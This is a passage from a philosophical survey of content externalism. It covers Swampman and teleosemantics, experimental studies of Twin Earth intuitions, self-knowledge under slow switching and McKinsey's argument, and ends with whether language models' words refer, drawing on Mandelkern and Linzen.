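If biologists discovered that human beings had no ancestors and had come together by chance, we would surely conclude that teleosemantics was false, not that nobody had ever believed anything. A teleosemanticist can accept this. If chemists had found XYZ in our lakes, we would have concluded that water was XYZ. It doesn't follow that XYZ is water, given that the lakes actually contain H2O. Similarly, it doesn't follow that Swampman has thoughts, given where human thoughts actually come from.

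Neander also offered an explanation of why the judgement about Swampman is so tempting. Anything in nature that is intricately organised as if to do a job has come from selection or design, so we are used to inferring functions from appearances. This habit misleads us when we consider an imaginary exception such as Swampman.

A chemist could tell XYZ from H2O by testing a sample, but no test of Swampman's body would distinguish it from Davidson's. So if thinking has a hidden nature, that nature lies in the thinker's history. Defenders answer that biology already has categories that depend on history, such as offspring and species, and "kidney" seems to be another. If biologists classified organs by what they can do now, Swampman's kidneys would count, but the kidneys of many people on dialysis would not. These examples show that a scientific category *can* depend on history, but not that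 thought is such a category.

Millikan's view of unconscious thought counts against her here. Many people in the nineteenth century felt that the idea of an unconscious thought was a contradiction. She thinks they were wrong, because anything that is enough like thought in every other way that matters deserves the name. A critic can say the same about thought without a history. Millikan would answer that Swampman is not enough like a thinker, because nothing determines what his thoughts are about. That may be right, but it is a separate argument, and the comparison with water doesn't support it. The comparison stops the judgement about Swampman from refuting teleosemantics on its own, but it gives no reason to believe teleosemantics.

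*Teleosemantics and Swampman* accepts the comparison but tries to strengthen it with another imaginary creature, Swampwoman. She looks like Ruth Millikan, but her brain matches Millikan's rather badly and she copes poorly with the world. We are not inclined to say that she has many false beliefs about Millikan's family and cats. If someone scrambled Millikan's own brain until it matched Swampwoman's, we would be much more inclined to say that Millikan had false beliefs about her family and cats.

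Anyone who trusts our judgement about Swampman should presumably trust our judgement about this case too. If that judgement is right, two people with matching brains can differ in what they believe because only one of them has a past. But this shows only that a past makes a difference to those who have one, which is compatible with Swampman having thoughts. Fodor's critics made the same point about Davidson on the morning after an unnoticed swap.

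### The first creature with a new kind of state

Papineau admitted that a large number of real Swampmen would show that teleosemantics was false, though theorists might dismiss a few for the sake of a simple theory, as a chemist might dismiss a rare substance that behaves like water. Peters argues that many real Swampmen have existed.

His example is an animal that lived before any creature had evolved representations. A random mutation gives it a new inner state, which occurs when a certain kind of thing is nearby and makes the animal respond in a way that helps it survive. It lives longer and has many offspring, which inherit the state and behave in the same way. On a teleosemantic theory, the state can have content in the offspring, where it has a very short history of selection, but not in the mother, where it has none. Yet the mother does everything that her offspring do. Peters concludes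 that she is a Swampman as far as this state is concerned, and that there must have been an animal like her for every kind of representation.

The mother is not a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of her offspring, but Peters thinks this doesn't matter because they have the same relevant dispositions. His argument also doesn't require representation to have emerged suddenly. Even if it emerged by tiny steps, one of those steps led from a state that was not a representation to one that was.

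The argument shows that teleosemantics has odd consequences for real animals, but it lacks most of what made Swampman persuasive. People are confident that Swampman has thoughts because he seems to hold conversations and write philosophy. Few people have a firm opinion about whether a new state in a primitive animal represents something or merely responds to it, so hardly anyone will find it incredible if a teleosemanticist says that the mother's state was not yet a representation.

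Peters also overestimates how many such animals there have been. On Millikan's theory, a mechanism with an old function can give new functions to what it produces, as when a chameleon's skin turns a shade no chameleon has been before. So the first person to think about quarks didn't need a history of selection for thoughts about quarks. Only representations that depend directly on a new mutation raise the problem.

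Graham Macdonald and Robert Cummins raised a related difficulty, which Peters mentions. If the mother's state represents nothing, then representing something cannot have helped her survive, so selection never favoured representation as such. A teleosemanticist should probably accept this. Selection favoured early hearts because they pumped, not because they already had the function of pumping, and it favoured the mother's state because it occurred at the right times. But if so, having content did not make these states useful, which will disappoint anyone who hoped that content would explain their success.

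Peters thinks the problem is worse for Dretske, who held that conscious experience is a kind of representation. On that view, the first animal with a new kind of experience was the mutant's offspring, and the mutant behaved in the same way without it. Peters infers that the experience made no difference to behaviour, which is absurd if experiences include pain. Michael Tye, who has a similar theory of experience, once suggested that a creature without a history can have states with content if they help it function well in its surroundings. Peters replies with the example of an animal that wastes energy by always fleeing from a harmless, slithery creature. If the slithery creatures caught a disease that was deadly to the animal, fleeing would become useful, and on Tye's proposal the animal could become conscious because the other creatures had fallen ill. Tye later agreed with Dretske that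 Swampman has no experiences.

Peters's inference needs more support, because two animals can behave alike for different reasons. But on Dretske's view the only relevant difference between mother and offspring is their ancestry, and it is hard to believe that ancestry could determine whether a burn hurts.

### What ordinary speakers say

Some critics object to any use of intuitions about content. Cummins argued in 1998 that we trust an instrument such as a telescope because we can check it against things we know in some other way. We have no other way of finding out what Oscar's twin believes, so we can't check whether our intuitions about him are reliable. This is a serious worry, though it applies to much of philosophy.

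Noam Chomsky objected in 1995 that "reference" and "extension" are technical terms, so ordinary speakers have no intuitions about them. Speakers can say whether they would call something water, but he pointed out that their answer depends on more than what the liquid is made of. Water becomes tea when someone dips a tea bag in it, but the same liquid would still be water if it came out of the tap because the water company had used tea leaves as a filter. A 1994 experiment by Barbara Malt supports him. Her participants judged tea to be 91% H2O and salt water only 83%, although salt water is presumably water and tea is not.

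Psychologists and philosophers have since asked ordinary speakers about Twin Earth. Tobia, Newman and Knobe (2019), in *Water is and is not H2O*, recruited 600 people online and gave each one a story about water, gold or tigers. In half of the stories, the thing on Twin Earth had all the familiar outward features but a different inner nature. Participants chose which of three statements they agreed with most. For water, the statements were that the liquid is water, that it is not water, and that it is water in one sense but ultimately, in another sense, "not truly water at all". The results below come from the 391 participants across all the stories who answered both comprehension questions correctly.

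| Lookalike with a different inner nature | A member in one sense but not in another | A member | Not a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 54% | 21% | 25% |
| Gold | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Tigers | 42% | 21% | 37% |

So only a quarter gave the answer about water that most philosophers have taken for granted. When the thing on Twin Earth also looked different, between 69% and 81% said it was not a member of the kind.

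Some people may have chosen the long third statement just to avoid a choice. So in a second experiment, 182 new participants rated its two halves separately, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). For lookalikes, the average rating was 4.73 for the claim that "there's a sense in which" the thing is a member and 4.39 for the claim that there's a sense in which it is not. Both averages were slightly but significantly above the midpoint of 4. In later experiments, Tobia and colleagues found that context affects people's answers, and they extended the work to genetically modified organisms and to graduate students at elite universities.

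In three experiments described in *Reports from Twin Earth*, Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä (2019) also found that both appearance and underlying nature matter to people's judgements. But they describe the judgements as a matter of degree, with a new sample counting as water to the extent that it resembles familiar samples. This suggests a single standard that combines appearance and composition, whereas Tobia and colleagues think their results point to two separate standards. On either account, far fewer people judge that XYZ is simply not water than Putnam's readers assumed.

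Externalism could survive these results if "water" has two senses, one that depends on appearance and another that depends on composition. Oscar and his twin may well share the belief that water quenches thirst in the first sense, but they don't share it in the second if Putnam is right about what fixes the composition that each man's word requires. Internalism is the view that duplicates share *all* their beliefs, so a difference in the second sense would be enough to refute it. The graded results are more awkward for Putnam, since they suggest that XYZ is partly water and that there may be no sense in which Oscar's word fully excludes it.

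The participants in these studies classified things, but nobody asked them what Oscar's twin believes. Someone could think that XYZ is not truly water and still think that the twins have the same belief. The experiments also did not test the arthritis case or Swampman. The arthritis case would be easier to test, because it describes an ordinary situation in which a patient misuses a medical term. Burge's argument depends on whether people would naturally say that this patient believes he has arthritis in his thigh.

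### Could there be a Swampman?

Our judgement about Swampman may be untrustworthy because the story makes no sense. *Why 'Swampman' would not even get as far as thinking* claims that nobody can describe him coherently, because he must both match Davidson in every physical respect and come into existence in an instant. Nothing moves during an instant that has no duration, so Swampman would not be in motion as Davidson was. He would also have no present, if William James was right that what we experience as the present lasts for a short time. According to the paper, the only way to repair the story is to have Swampman appear exactly where Davidson stood and share Davidson's past, but then he would be Davidson.

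The point about motion seems mistaken. Physicists treat a molecule's velocity as part of its state at an instant, so Davidson can stipulate that Swampman's molecules have the right velocities as well as positions. The paper anticipates a reply like this, claiming that its argument needs only a metaphorical sense in which Swampman is not in motion. It is hard to see why a metaphorical difference should stop him from thinking. The point about the present is better, but it affects only his first moment. After a few seconds he has had time to experience something, and philosophers can ask their question about him then.

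Millikan ends her paper on Swampman with a different doubt, which she offers as "comic relief". Biologists have told her that nobody can make a large molecule such as haemoglobin by throwing its components together, because they won't stick. Cells build such molecules through long chains of reactions, each needing the right helper molecules at the right moment. Physicists, however, say that the basic laws work equally well in both directions of time, so an isolated system would run backwards if someone reversed the motion of every particle in it.

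This suggests a way to make Swampman. If Davidson died and decomposed in the swamp, and the motion of every particle involved were then reversed, the swamp would slowly assemble a human body. But this body would also run backwards. Its cells would grow younger, and its digestive system would turn nutrients back into hamburgers. Its most recent "memories" would be of movements it was about to make. Light would leave its eyes and meet the ordinary light coming in. Millikan wonders whether such a creature could adjust in time to behave normally with Davidson's wife, or whether the friction between it and its surroundings would destroy it at once.

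She has shown that one way of making a replica produces the wrong creature, but not that every way would. A replica of Davidson as he was in the swamp would need molecules that were already moving in the usual direction, and her argument doesn't rule out an extremely unlikely accident that produced them. Even if the laws of nature did rule it out, this would matter only for a thesis about physically possible creatures. Davidson and Millikan both make claims about what thought *requires*, and people can reasonably test such claims against physically impossible situations.

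Swampman's improbability is a better reason to be cautious about our judgements than to dismiss the story. We learned to recognise thinkers in a world where everything that talks has a past, so our judgements may well be unreliable about something that talks but has no past. This concern does not apply to the arthritis case, since we often meet people who misunderstand a word.

### An argument without imaginary cases

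If judgements about strange cases are so uncertain, an argument for externalism that doesn't need them would be useful. Yli-Vakkuri (2017) offers one in *Semantic externalism without thought experiments*. He believes Putnam's thought experiment succeeded, but he thinks the literature has spent too long on the details of Twin Earth and its variants, and that opponents will find it harder to resist a short deduction from principles they already accept.

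The argument concerns *corresponding* beliefs, which occupy the same place in the minds of two duplicates, much as their hearts occupy the same place in their bodies. It has two premises:

1. Corresponding beliefs of duplicates can differ in truth value, meaning that one is true and the other false.
2. Necessarily, a belief has the same truth value as its content.
3. So corresponding beliefs of duplicates can differ in content.

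To see why the conclusion follows, let *c(x)* be the content of a belief *x*, and let *v* give the truth value of a belief or a content. Suppose that internalism is true and that *x* and *y* are corresponding beliefs of duplicates. Then *c(x)* = *c(y)*, and by the second premise:

*v(x) = v(c(x)) = v(c(y)) = v(y)*

Corresponding beliefs would then always have the same truth value, which contradicts the first premise. The reasoning is valid. Yli-Vakkuri compares duplicates in the same world, so the argument also avoids a possible mistake in the arthritis case, where one content could be true in one possible world and false in another.

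He takes the first premise to be obvious, since whether a belief is true usually depends on the world outside the believer. He defends the second by arguing that an exception would be absurd. Jones would have to believe that Antwerp is in Belgium, and his belief would have to be false even though Antwerp is in Belgium.

Sawyer (2018) argues in *Is there a deductive argument for semantic externalism?* that this argument does not prove externalism, though she is an externalist and would welcome a proof. In her view, an internalist can deny the second premise for some beliefs and the first premise for all the others.

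Internalists should deny the second premise for beliefs that involve words like "I" and "that". Suppose a woman points at an apple and thinks "that is an apple", while her duplicate points at a pear and also thinks "that is an apple". The first belief is true and the second is false. An internalist can say that both have the content "... is an apple", with a gap where the object would go. This content is neither true nor false until someone applies it to an object, so it doesn't share either belief's truth value.

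David Lewis suggested a similar treatment of beliefs about oneself, which Neil Feit has defended. The review of *Belief about the Self* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* illustrates Feit's view with Hume and a duplicate called Heimson, who both believe that they wrote Hume's *Treatise*. On Feit's view, they believe the same thing, because the content is a property, *having written the Treatise*, which each man attributes to himself. A property is not true or false on its own, so Hume can be right and Heimson wrong even though the content is the same.

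Yli-Vakkuri anticipated that internalists might appeal to Lewis, and replied that this would commit them to absurdities like the one about Antwerp. But that absurdity arises only if the content is a complete claim, such as that Antwerp is in Belgium, and Sawyer's internalist agrees that the second premise holds for complete claims.

For those beliefs, the internalist denies the first premise. Suppose Oscar and his twin both think "water always contains oxygen". An externalist would say that Oscar is right and his twin is wrong, because XYZ contains no oxygen. Segal holds that both men's word "water" applies to H2O, XYZ and anything else they couldn't tell apart from these, so XYZ makes both beliefs false. In the arthritis case, Segal says both patients believe that *tharthritis* can spread to the thigh, and both are right. Facts outside the thinker still determine whether these beliefs are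 true, but they do so in the same way for every duplicate.

Sawyer's reply does create a difficulty for internalists. If the content of a belief is whatever determines when it is true, then "... is an apple" is at most part of the content of the woman's belief. Yli-Vakkuri can fairly say that he has refuted the claim that duplicates share all their contents in this full sense. But internalists had already given up that claim when they made an exception for beliefs about particular individuals, such as Juhani's belief that Juhani is hungry. The remaining dispute is whether duplicates share their general beliefs, such as those about water or arthritis. To refute internalism about general beliefs, Yli-Vakkuri needs a pair of duplicates whose general beliefs differ in truth value. The obvious candidates are Oscar and his twin, but their beliefs differ in this way only if Putnam was right that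 Oscar's word "water" does not apply to XYZ.

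## Whether a thinker moved to a new environment knows what it thinks

If Putnam is right, Oscar believes that water is wet and his twin believes that twater is wet, although neither could tell the two liquids apart. Oscar would then seem to need a chemical test to find out what he believes. That is hard to accept, because people usually know what they think without examining the world around them, which philosophers call knowing it "from the armchair". *Reconciling Content-Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (Sorgiovanni, 2015) contrasts this with our knowledge of other people's thoughts, which we infer from what they say and do.

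In *Content and Self-Knowledge* (1989), Boghossian argued that we could not know our own minds if a thought's content depended on its relations to other things. We don't usually infer our thoughts from other beliefs, so we must know them either by some kind of inner observation or on the basis of nothing. Inner observation seems unable to reveal such relations, just as examining a mark on the skin can't reveal whether a mosquito made it. If we know our thoughts on the basis of nothing, it is unclear why this is an achievement. Boghossian thought we could not accept that we don't know our own minds. But according to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of his collected papers, *Content and Justification*, he still sees no satisfactory explanation of how we could know them if externalism is true.

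### A move to Twin Earth

In 1988 Burge described a person who is secretly moved between Earth and Twin Earth and stays in each place long enough to pick up the local concepts. Philosophers call this slow switching. Boghossian calls the traveller Peter. A single move is enough to raise the problem, as when a government agent takes Peter to Twin Earth while he sleeps.

On the first day, Peter pours a glass of XYZ and says "this is water". He still means water, like Davidson on the morning after an unnoticed swap, so he is wrong about what is in the glass.

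Over the next few years Peter drinks XYZ, swims in it and talks about it with people who have never come across anything else. Externalists generally think that his word "water" gradually comes to mean twater, at least when he talks about what is around him. Burge doesn't say how long this takes, and the meaning may not change on any particular day. Peter doesn't notice the change, but when he now says "this is water" of a glass of XYZ, he is right.

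His memories are harder to describe. Ten years after the move, he says "I drank water as a child". Externalists disagree about whether "water" still means water in that sentence:

| When Peter speaks | "This is water", said of a glass of XYZ | "I drank water as a child" |
|---|---|---|
| First day | False, because he means water | True |
| Ten years later, if memory keeps its old content | True, because he means twater | True, because here he still means water |
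| Ten years later, if memory changes with the word | True, because he means twater | False, because he drank no twater as a child |

Michael Tye and Peter Ludlow have argued that the content of memories changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) gives a supporting example. Peter says that he now drinks only water, but that years ago he drank water with gin in it. He is comparing his past and present habits, so he seems to be talking about the same liquid throughout, and that liquid is now twater. But the comparison only requires Peter to *think* he is talking about one liquid, and he could be wrong about that.

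Ludlow also pointed out that changing memories would be useful. If Peter learned on Earth that people can drown in water, it is a good thing if he now remembers that they can drown in twater. This makes sense for general knowledge but not for memories of particular events. It would be strange if a move that Peter never noticed could turn an accurate memory of his childhood into a false one. Burge holds that a memory that is working properly preserves the content of the original thought, and he seems right about such cases. (Ludlow later gave up his view for a different one.)

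If Burge is right, Peter ends up using one word for two concepts without knowing that he has two. Boghossian, in *Further thoughts on the transparency of mental content*, calls this cohabitation, and adds that it doesn't require other planets. If a community's experts determine what its members mean, as in the arthritis case, then anyone who moves between communities with different usage could acquire a second concept without noticing. Ludlow gave the real example of "chicory" and "endive", whose meanings are swapped between British and American English. An American who settles in Britain and can't tell the two plants apart might gradually come to mean a different plant by "endive".

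### Burge's self-verifying judgements

Suppose that ten years after the move Peter says "I am thinking that water is wet". He can't tell by reflection alone whether his thought is about water or twater, so it seems that he doesn't know what he is thinking. Burge accepts that Peter can't tell them apart this way, but denies that this conclusion follows.

His reply concerns judgements of this form:

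*I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet.*

To make this judgement, Peter has to think that water is wet, and that is all he judges himself to be doing. So making the judgement makes it true, much as saying "I am speaking" does. The judgement also can't get the content of the thought wrong, because it includes the thought, and "water" means the same in both, whether that is water or twater. Peter therefore can't be thinking about twater while judging, in this way, that he is thinking about water.

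Peter is often compared with a driver who sees a barn. Normally she knows that it is a barn, even though she couldn't tell it from a painted front. But in a district full of barn fronts she doesn't know, even if she is looking at the only real barn, because she would have believed the same thing in front of a fake. Peter is in a better position, because if he had been thinking about twater, he would have correctly judged that his thought was about twater. Kevin Falvey and Joseph Owens used this point in 1994 to argue that Peter's judgement tracks the truth even though he can't tell the two possibilities apart.

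Burge adds that Peter doesn't need to know the conditions that make his thought possible, such as having lived among people who drink H2O. Max de Gaynesford objected in 1996 that Peter can't assume these conditions hold. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, de Gaynesford thinks that if we can be wrong about such conditions, we can also be wrong about our thoughts. This doesn't seem to follow, because even if Peter is wrong about which planet he is on, his judgement about his thought still has the same content as the thought itself.

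### What the reply does not secure

Burge's reply guarantees that a judgement of this form is true whenever someone makes it, wherever they are. People ordinarily claim to know more than this about their minds.

Burge's argument guarantees that a thinker is right about the content of her thought, but not about her attitude to it. "Thinking" here means only having the content in mind, so a woman who judges "I am thinking that my brother is honest" is right even if she doesn't believe that he is. If she judges instead that she *believes* he is honest, the argument doesn't rule out that she is deceiving herself. It also covers only what someone is thinking at that moment, not the beliefs Peter holds while he is asleep or what he was thinking an hour ago.

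The reply also doesn't give Peter what Falvey and Owens call comparative knowledge. He can't tell whether his thought is about water or twater, or whether the same words would have expressed the same thought ten years earlier. He may not understand his thought very well either. Burge's arthritis patient, for example, can correctly judge "I am thinking that I have arthritis in my thigh" without knowing what arthritis is.

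One can also doubt whether a judgement that is bound to be true counts as knowledge. Someone who correctly guesses a mathematical theorem doesn't know it, even though the guess is bound to be true. Burge can reply that Peter isn't guessing, since the thought that makes his judgement true is part of the judgement. But Parent (2015), in *Externalism and "knowing what" one thinks*, distinguishes knowing *that* one is thinking that water is wet from knowing *what* one is thinking, and holds that what counts as knowing what one thinks depends on the purpose. Peter doesn't know what he thinks if the purpose is to distinguish water from twater, but his judgement may be enough to answer someone who doubts that he knows anything for certain.

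Boghossian's memory argument tries to show that self-verifying judgements are not knowledge. It imagines that Peter makes one before the move and that we ask him about it years later:

1. If Peter has forgotten nothing, he still knows whatever he knew before the move.
2. Peter has forgotten nothing.
3. Peter does not know now that he was thinking that water is wet.
4. So Peter did not know it before the move either.

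Critics have given reasons to reject each premise, so the argument doesn't show that Peter lacked knowledge at the time. Anthony Brueckner argued against the first premise by pointing out that people can lose knowledge without forgetting anything, as the driver would if she remembered everything about the barn but then entered the district full of fronts. He also suggested that if Peter's memories now concern twater, he has forgotten something, which makes the second premise false. Burge rejects the third premise because he thinks memory preserves the old content, so Peter still knows what he thought.

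Many externalists add that the problem is remote from ordinary life. People whom nobody has moved don't need to rule out thoughts about twater, just as drivers in a normal district don't need to rule out barn fronts. Ludlow replied that smaller switches happen all the time, as with "chicory", or with "pragmatism", which different groups of philosophers use for different theories. Even if he is right, this shows only that some people sometimes lack comparative knowledge. Sanford Goldberg raised a harder case in which someone tells Peter about the moves. Peter now realises that "I am thinking that water is wet" could express either of two thoughts, and he can't work out which by reflection. His judgement is still true, but it would be odd for him to claim that he knows exactly what he is thinking.

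### Reasoning with two concepts

Boghossian has another argument that doesn't depend on whether Peter's judgements about his thoughts are true. Before the move, Peter saw the singer Luciano Pavarotti floating in a lake. Years later on Twin Earth, he reasons:

1. Whoever floats on water gets wet.
2. Pavarotti once floated on water.
3. So Pavarotti once got wet.

If Peter has two concepts, the first premise may be about twater, the liquid he now swims in, while the second is a memory about water. The argument is then invalid, because it uses one word for two liquids, and Peter can't discover this by thinking about it. Its conclusion happens to be true, but the same mistake can lead him to a false one. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge*, Peter remembers that Pavarotti once swam in Lake Taupo, and on Twin Earth he buys new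 albums by Pavarotti's twin. He might falsely conclude that the singer on his latest album once swam in Lake Taupo.

Boghossian presents the problem as a conflict between three claims:

- A rational person can avoid simple fallacies by reflection alone.
- Peter can't avoid this fallacy by reflection alone.
- Peter is fully rational.

Tye rejects the second claim by denying that Peter has two concepts. He holds that the new concept completely replaces the old one, so the argument is valid. But the second premise is then false, because Pavarotti never floated on twater, and Peter's once accurate memory has become false.

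Burge also rejects the second claim, although he accepts that Peter has two concepts. He thinks that when Peter uses a memory in reasoning, its content carries over to the other steps, so "water" means the same throughout. In *The transparency of mental content revisited*, Boghossian repeats Jessica Brown's 2004 objection that the concepts Peter uses would then depend on the order in which he thinks of the premises. If he starts with the memory, both premises are about water, but if he starts with the general claim, they may both be about twater. This is awkward because the order of the premises shouldn't affect what they mean.

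Roy Sorensen and Paulo Faria reject the third claim, arguing that being rational, like being moral, is partly a matter of luck, and that Peter is unlucky. Mark Sainsbury and Tye more plausibly reject the first claim in their 2012 book. They imagine someone who hears that all reindeer have four legs, that Rudolph is a reindeer, and that Rudolph therefore has four legs. The hearer doesn't know that the speaker has used "Rudolph" for a reindeer in one line and for a man in another. The hearer accepts an invalid argument but has done nothing irrational. Peter likewise has good reason to assume that "water" has one meaning.

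Boghossian answers that we need to distinguish lacking information from mishandling it. We call only the second irrational, and handling information well has traditionally included avoiding simple contradictions and fallacies. If Peter must learn about chemistry and planets to discover that his reasoning is invalid, the distinction blurs. Externalism does have this drawback, but Peter's mistake looks much more like a lack of information, since telling him about the move would be enough to correct it.

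Sorgiovanni thinks the problem is more serious for Burge, who holds that a person's reasons are rational relations between their mental states. If moving to a new environment can prevent people from knowing how their thoughts are related, it can prevent them from knowing what reasons they have. Burge's guarantee doesn't help, because it covers one thought at a time, and Peter needs to know that two thoughts share a concept.

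Boghossian also questions whether Peter really has two concepts. Anyone who has the concepts of coriander and diamond can ask whether coriander is diamond, however silly the question. Peter can't intentionally ask whether water is twater, because he doesn't know that he has two concepts to compare. Perhaps after ten years his word "water" applies to both liquids, as the English word would have done if some of Earth's "water" had turned out to be XYZ. His reasoning would then be valid. But this suggestion is less attractive in the Pavarotti case, because if the name referred to two men at once, it would be hard to say which of them Peter remembers.

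### Davidson on why speakers know what they mean

Davidson thinks the problem arises from a false picture of the mind. In this picture, having a thought means having an object in front of the mind, and a person knows what the thought is by inspecting the object. If the object's identity depends on the outside world, inspecting it won't reveal which object it is. Some philosophers respond by looking for a narrow content that the mind can fully grasp.

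Davidson argues that no object would be suitable. Unless people knew everything about the object, there would be some sense in which they didn't know which object it was, and so didn't know what they were thinking. The object would have to have no hidden features, and he thinks no such objects exist. He concludes that we should give up the objects instead of looking for better ones. We still need contents to describe people's beliefs, but the believer doesn't have to inspect them. Similarly, we use numbers to describe the length of a plank without supposing there are numbers in the wood.

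This removes a reason for thinking that people *can't* know their thoughts, but Davidson also wants to explain why they normally do. In a 1984 essay, "First Person Authority", he rejects Gilbert Ryle's view that we know our own minds just as we know other people's, by observing what we say and do, only with more opportunities to observe. He also thinks it explains nothing to say that we have a special way of looking inside ourselves. His own explanation begins with someone who sincerely says "Wagner died happy":

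1. The speaker and the hearer both know that the speaker holds this sentence true.
2. If the speaker also knows what the sentence means, the speaker knows which belief it expresses.
3. The hearer knows which belief it expresses only after interpreting the sentence correctly.
4. There must be a presumption that speakers know what they mean, but there is no such presumption about hearers.
5. So there is a presumption that speakers know what they believe, and no such presumption about their hearers.

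Davidson supports the fourth premise with a case much like radical interpretation, in which two people who share no language have to learn to communicate. The hearer may easily misinterpret the speaker. But the speaker can't generally be wrong about what she means, because her words get their meaning from what she regularly applies them to. If she didn't use them consistently, there would be nothing for the hearer to interpret. Davidson allows that she can sometimes be wrong about what a word means or what she believes, but these mistakes have to be exceptions.

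This gives a sensible result for Peter. On his first day he is wrong about what is in the glass but not about what he means. If we ask him, he says he means water, and he does. Ten years later he gives the same answer and is right again, because we now have to interpret the word "water" in his answer differently too. The outside causes that seemed to threaten his knowledge of his thoughts also prevent him from regularly misusing his own words.

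Davidson's account explains more than Burge's self-verifying judgements do, because it covers lasting beliefs and desires as well as passing thoughts. But it offers only a presumption, whereas Burge offers a guarantee. It is also better at explaining why hearers must treat speakers as usually right than how Peter knows what he is thinking on a particular occasion, though Davidson would say that there is no special method to explain. Peter can truly say "my word 'water' applies to water" on either planet, so Davidson's account doesn't give him comparative knowledge either. And because the account concerns what a speaker means now, Peter can't use it to find out whether his memories and present beliefs are about the same liquid.

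### Could Oscar discover water by thinking?

Michael McKinsey argued in 1991 that externalism and armchair self-knowledge together would make it too easy to learn about the world. Oscar, whom nobody has moved, could reason as follows:

1. I am thinking that water is wet.
2. If I am thinking that water is wet, then *E*.
3. So *E*.

Here *E* is whatever fact about Oscar's surroundings must hold, according to externalism, for him to have thoughts about water, for example that water exists. If Oscar can know his thoughts from the armchair, he can know the first line. If philosophers establish externalism by reflecting on Twin Earth, he can apparently know the second line from the armchair too. He could then discover that water exists without looking, which is absurd. McKinsey concluded that if externalism is true, we can't know our thoughts from the armchair.

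Brueckner replied that Oscar can't know the second line from the armchair. Twin Earth may show that contact with water is enough for thoughts about water and that contact with XYZ is not, but it doesn't show that contact with water is necessary. As Burge pointed out in 1982, someone on a planet without water could think about it by working out a theory of H2O. Brown and Boghossian therefore proposed a weaker *E*, that either water exists or there is a community with the concept of water. If Oscar knows he has no theories about chemistry, he could rule out Burge's exception and infer that water or such a community exists, which still seems too much to learn without investigating the world.

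Externalists answer that there may be other ways of acquiring the concept that nobody has thought of. They can also point out that in Putnam's case, "water" excludes XYZ only because the liquid around Oscar has a common nature, which Oscar can't know without investigating. He can't even rule out by reflection alone that he lives on Dry Earth, where there is no liquid at all. He can work out roughly that *if* his word picks out a natural kind, then something outside him determines which one, but he can't infer from this what exists.

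McKinsey objects that this makes externalism trivial. If a thought about water requires something outside Oscar only in a sense that he can't discover by reflection, then so does every other thought he has, since he couldn't think at all if he hadn't been born. But the comparison is poor, because Oscar's birth is necessary for all his thoughts equally, while externalists are interested in facts that help determine that a thought is about water rather than something else.

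Martin Davies and Crispin Wright accept that Oscar can know both premises, but deny that he can use them to *find out* that water exists. They argue that an argument can't give someone a new reason to believe its conclusion if they already took the conclusion for granted in accepting the premises. Similarly, nobody can test a thermometer by reading the temperature from it and then checking the reading against that temperature. Oscar takes for granted that he isn't on Dry Earth when he accepts that he is having a thought about water. But if his self-knowledge depends on assuming that water exists, it no longer seems independent of what the world is like. Wright replies that Oscar is entitled to the assumption by default, unless something gives him reason to doubt it. Critics answer that Oscar would then already be entitled to believe that water exists without investigating the world, which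 is what McKinsey found absurd.

A few externalists accept more of McKinsey's conclusion. Bill Brewer argues that people have the concept of water only if they can pick out water by perception. On this view, Oscar already knew that water existed before he began to reason, so his knowledge of what he is thinking does not come from reflection alone. Sarah Sawyer allows that Oscar's reasoning gives him some justification for believing that *E*, but not enough to refute a sceptic. Brueckner's reply seems better than either, because it explains why Oscar can't draw the conclusion at all.

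It is less clear that Davidson can use this reply. He based his claim that thought requires a history on general reflection about language, not on science. So he could apparently work out by reflection alone that he is thinking, that whatever thinks has a past, and that he is therefore not a newly created Swampman. Swampman could not make this argument by mistake, since on Davidson's view he can't make any argument. But it is very odd that anyone could rule out such an accident just by reflecting. Millikan and Papineau can avoid this result because they regard their theory as scientific. If they are right, people need evidence to learn that thoughts require a history, so nobody can prove by reflection alone that they have a history.

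## Whether a language model's words and internal states are about anything

Oscar and Davidson clearly have thoughts, so the dispute is over what their duplicates share. It is less clear whether a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, has any content, and a copy can inherit content only if the original has some.

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) describe how it works in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* A program splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. Layer by layer, the network updates these embeddings using earlier tokens, then calculates how likely each possible next token is. In training, developers give it the start of a text, such as "Happy families are all alike; every unhappy family is unhappy in its own", and adjust the network's weights so that the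 real next word, "way", becomes more probable. After doing this with an enormous amount of human writing, they usually have people or other AI systems rate the model's answers, and adjust the weights again to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. When someone chats with the finished model, the weights stay fixed and only the activations change, which are temporary patterns of numbers that the network computes from the conversation.

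Philosophers have concentrated on models that learn only from text, because it is hardest to see how those models' words could be about the world. Many current models also take in images.

### Luke and the ants

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, adapt a contrast from Putnam. Suppose that ants crossing some sand happen to leave a trail shaped like the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and that Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends you a message with the same words. The ants' trail only looks like a sentence, but Luke's message is a real sentence that makes a false claim about Peano, since Gödel proved the theorem. Luke's word "Peano" must therefore refer to Peano.

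Luke knows almost nothing about Peano. He has read one short article, consisting of that single false sentence, and his only substantial belief about Peano is really true of Gödel. Following Putnam and Saul Kripke, Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that Luke's word refers to Peano because of its history. He got the name from people whose use of it goes back, through earlier speakers, to Peano himself, whereas the ants have no connection with those speakers.

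If a model trained on the same article then produces the same sentence, the argument is roughly this:

1. A word refers to something if its user belongs to a community whose use of the word traces back to that thing, even if the user has never met it and has no true beliefs about it.
2. A model trained on a community's writing belongs to that community in the relevant sense.
3. So the model's words refer to things that it has never met.

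Mandelkern and Linzen argue for the first premise but leave the second open. They think the way models converse is some evidence for the second premise, and that the usual reasons for doubting it are weak.

A separate objection to the conclusion itself is that a model receives only strings of symbols, and symbols alone can't determine what they stand for. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) takes a view of this kind, holding that a model learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France", not that Paris is the capital of France, and that a human reader has to supply the link to the city. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the strings in the training data have histories that connect them to things, and that these histories count whether or not the user knows about them. This seems a good reply to anyone who thinks reference requires contact with the thing, since Luke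 can refer to Peano without having had contact with him.

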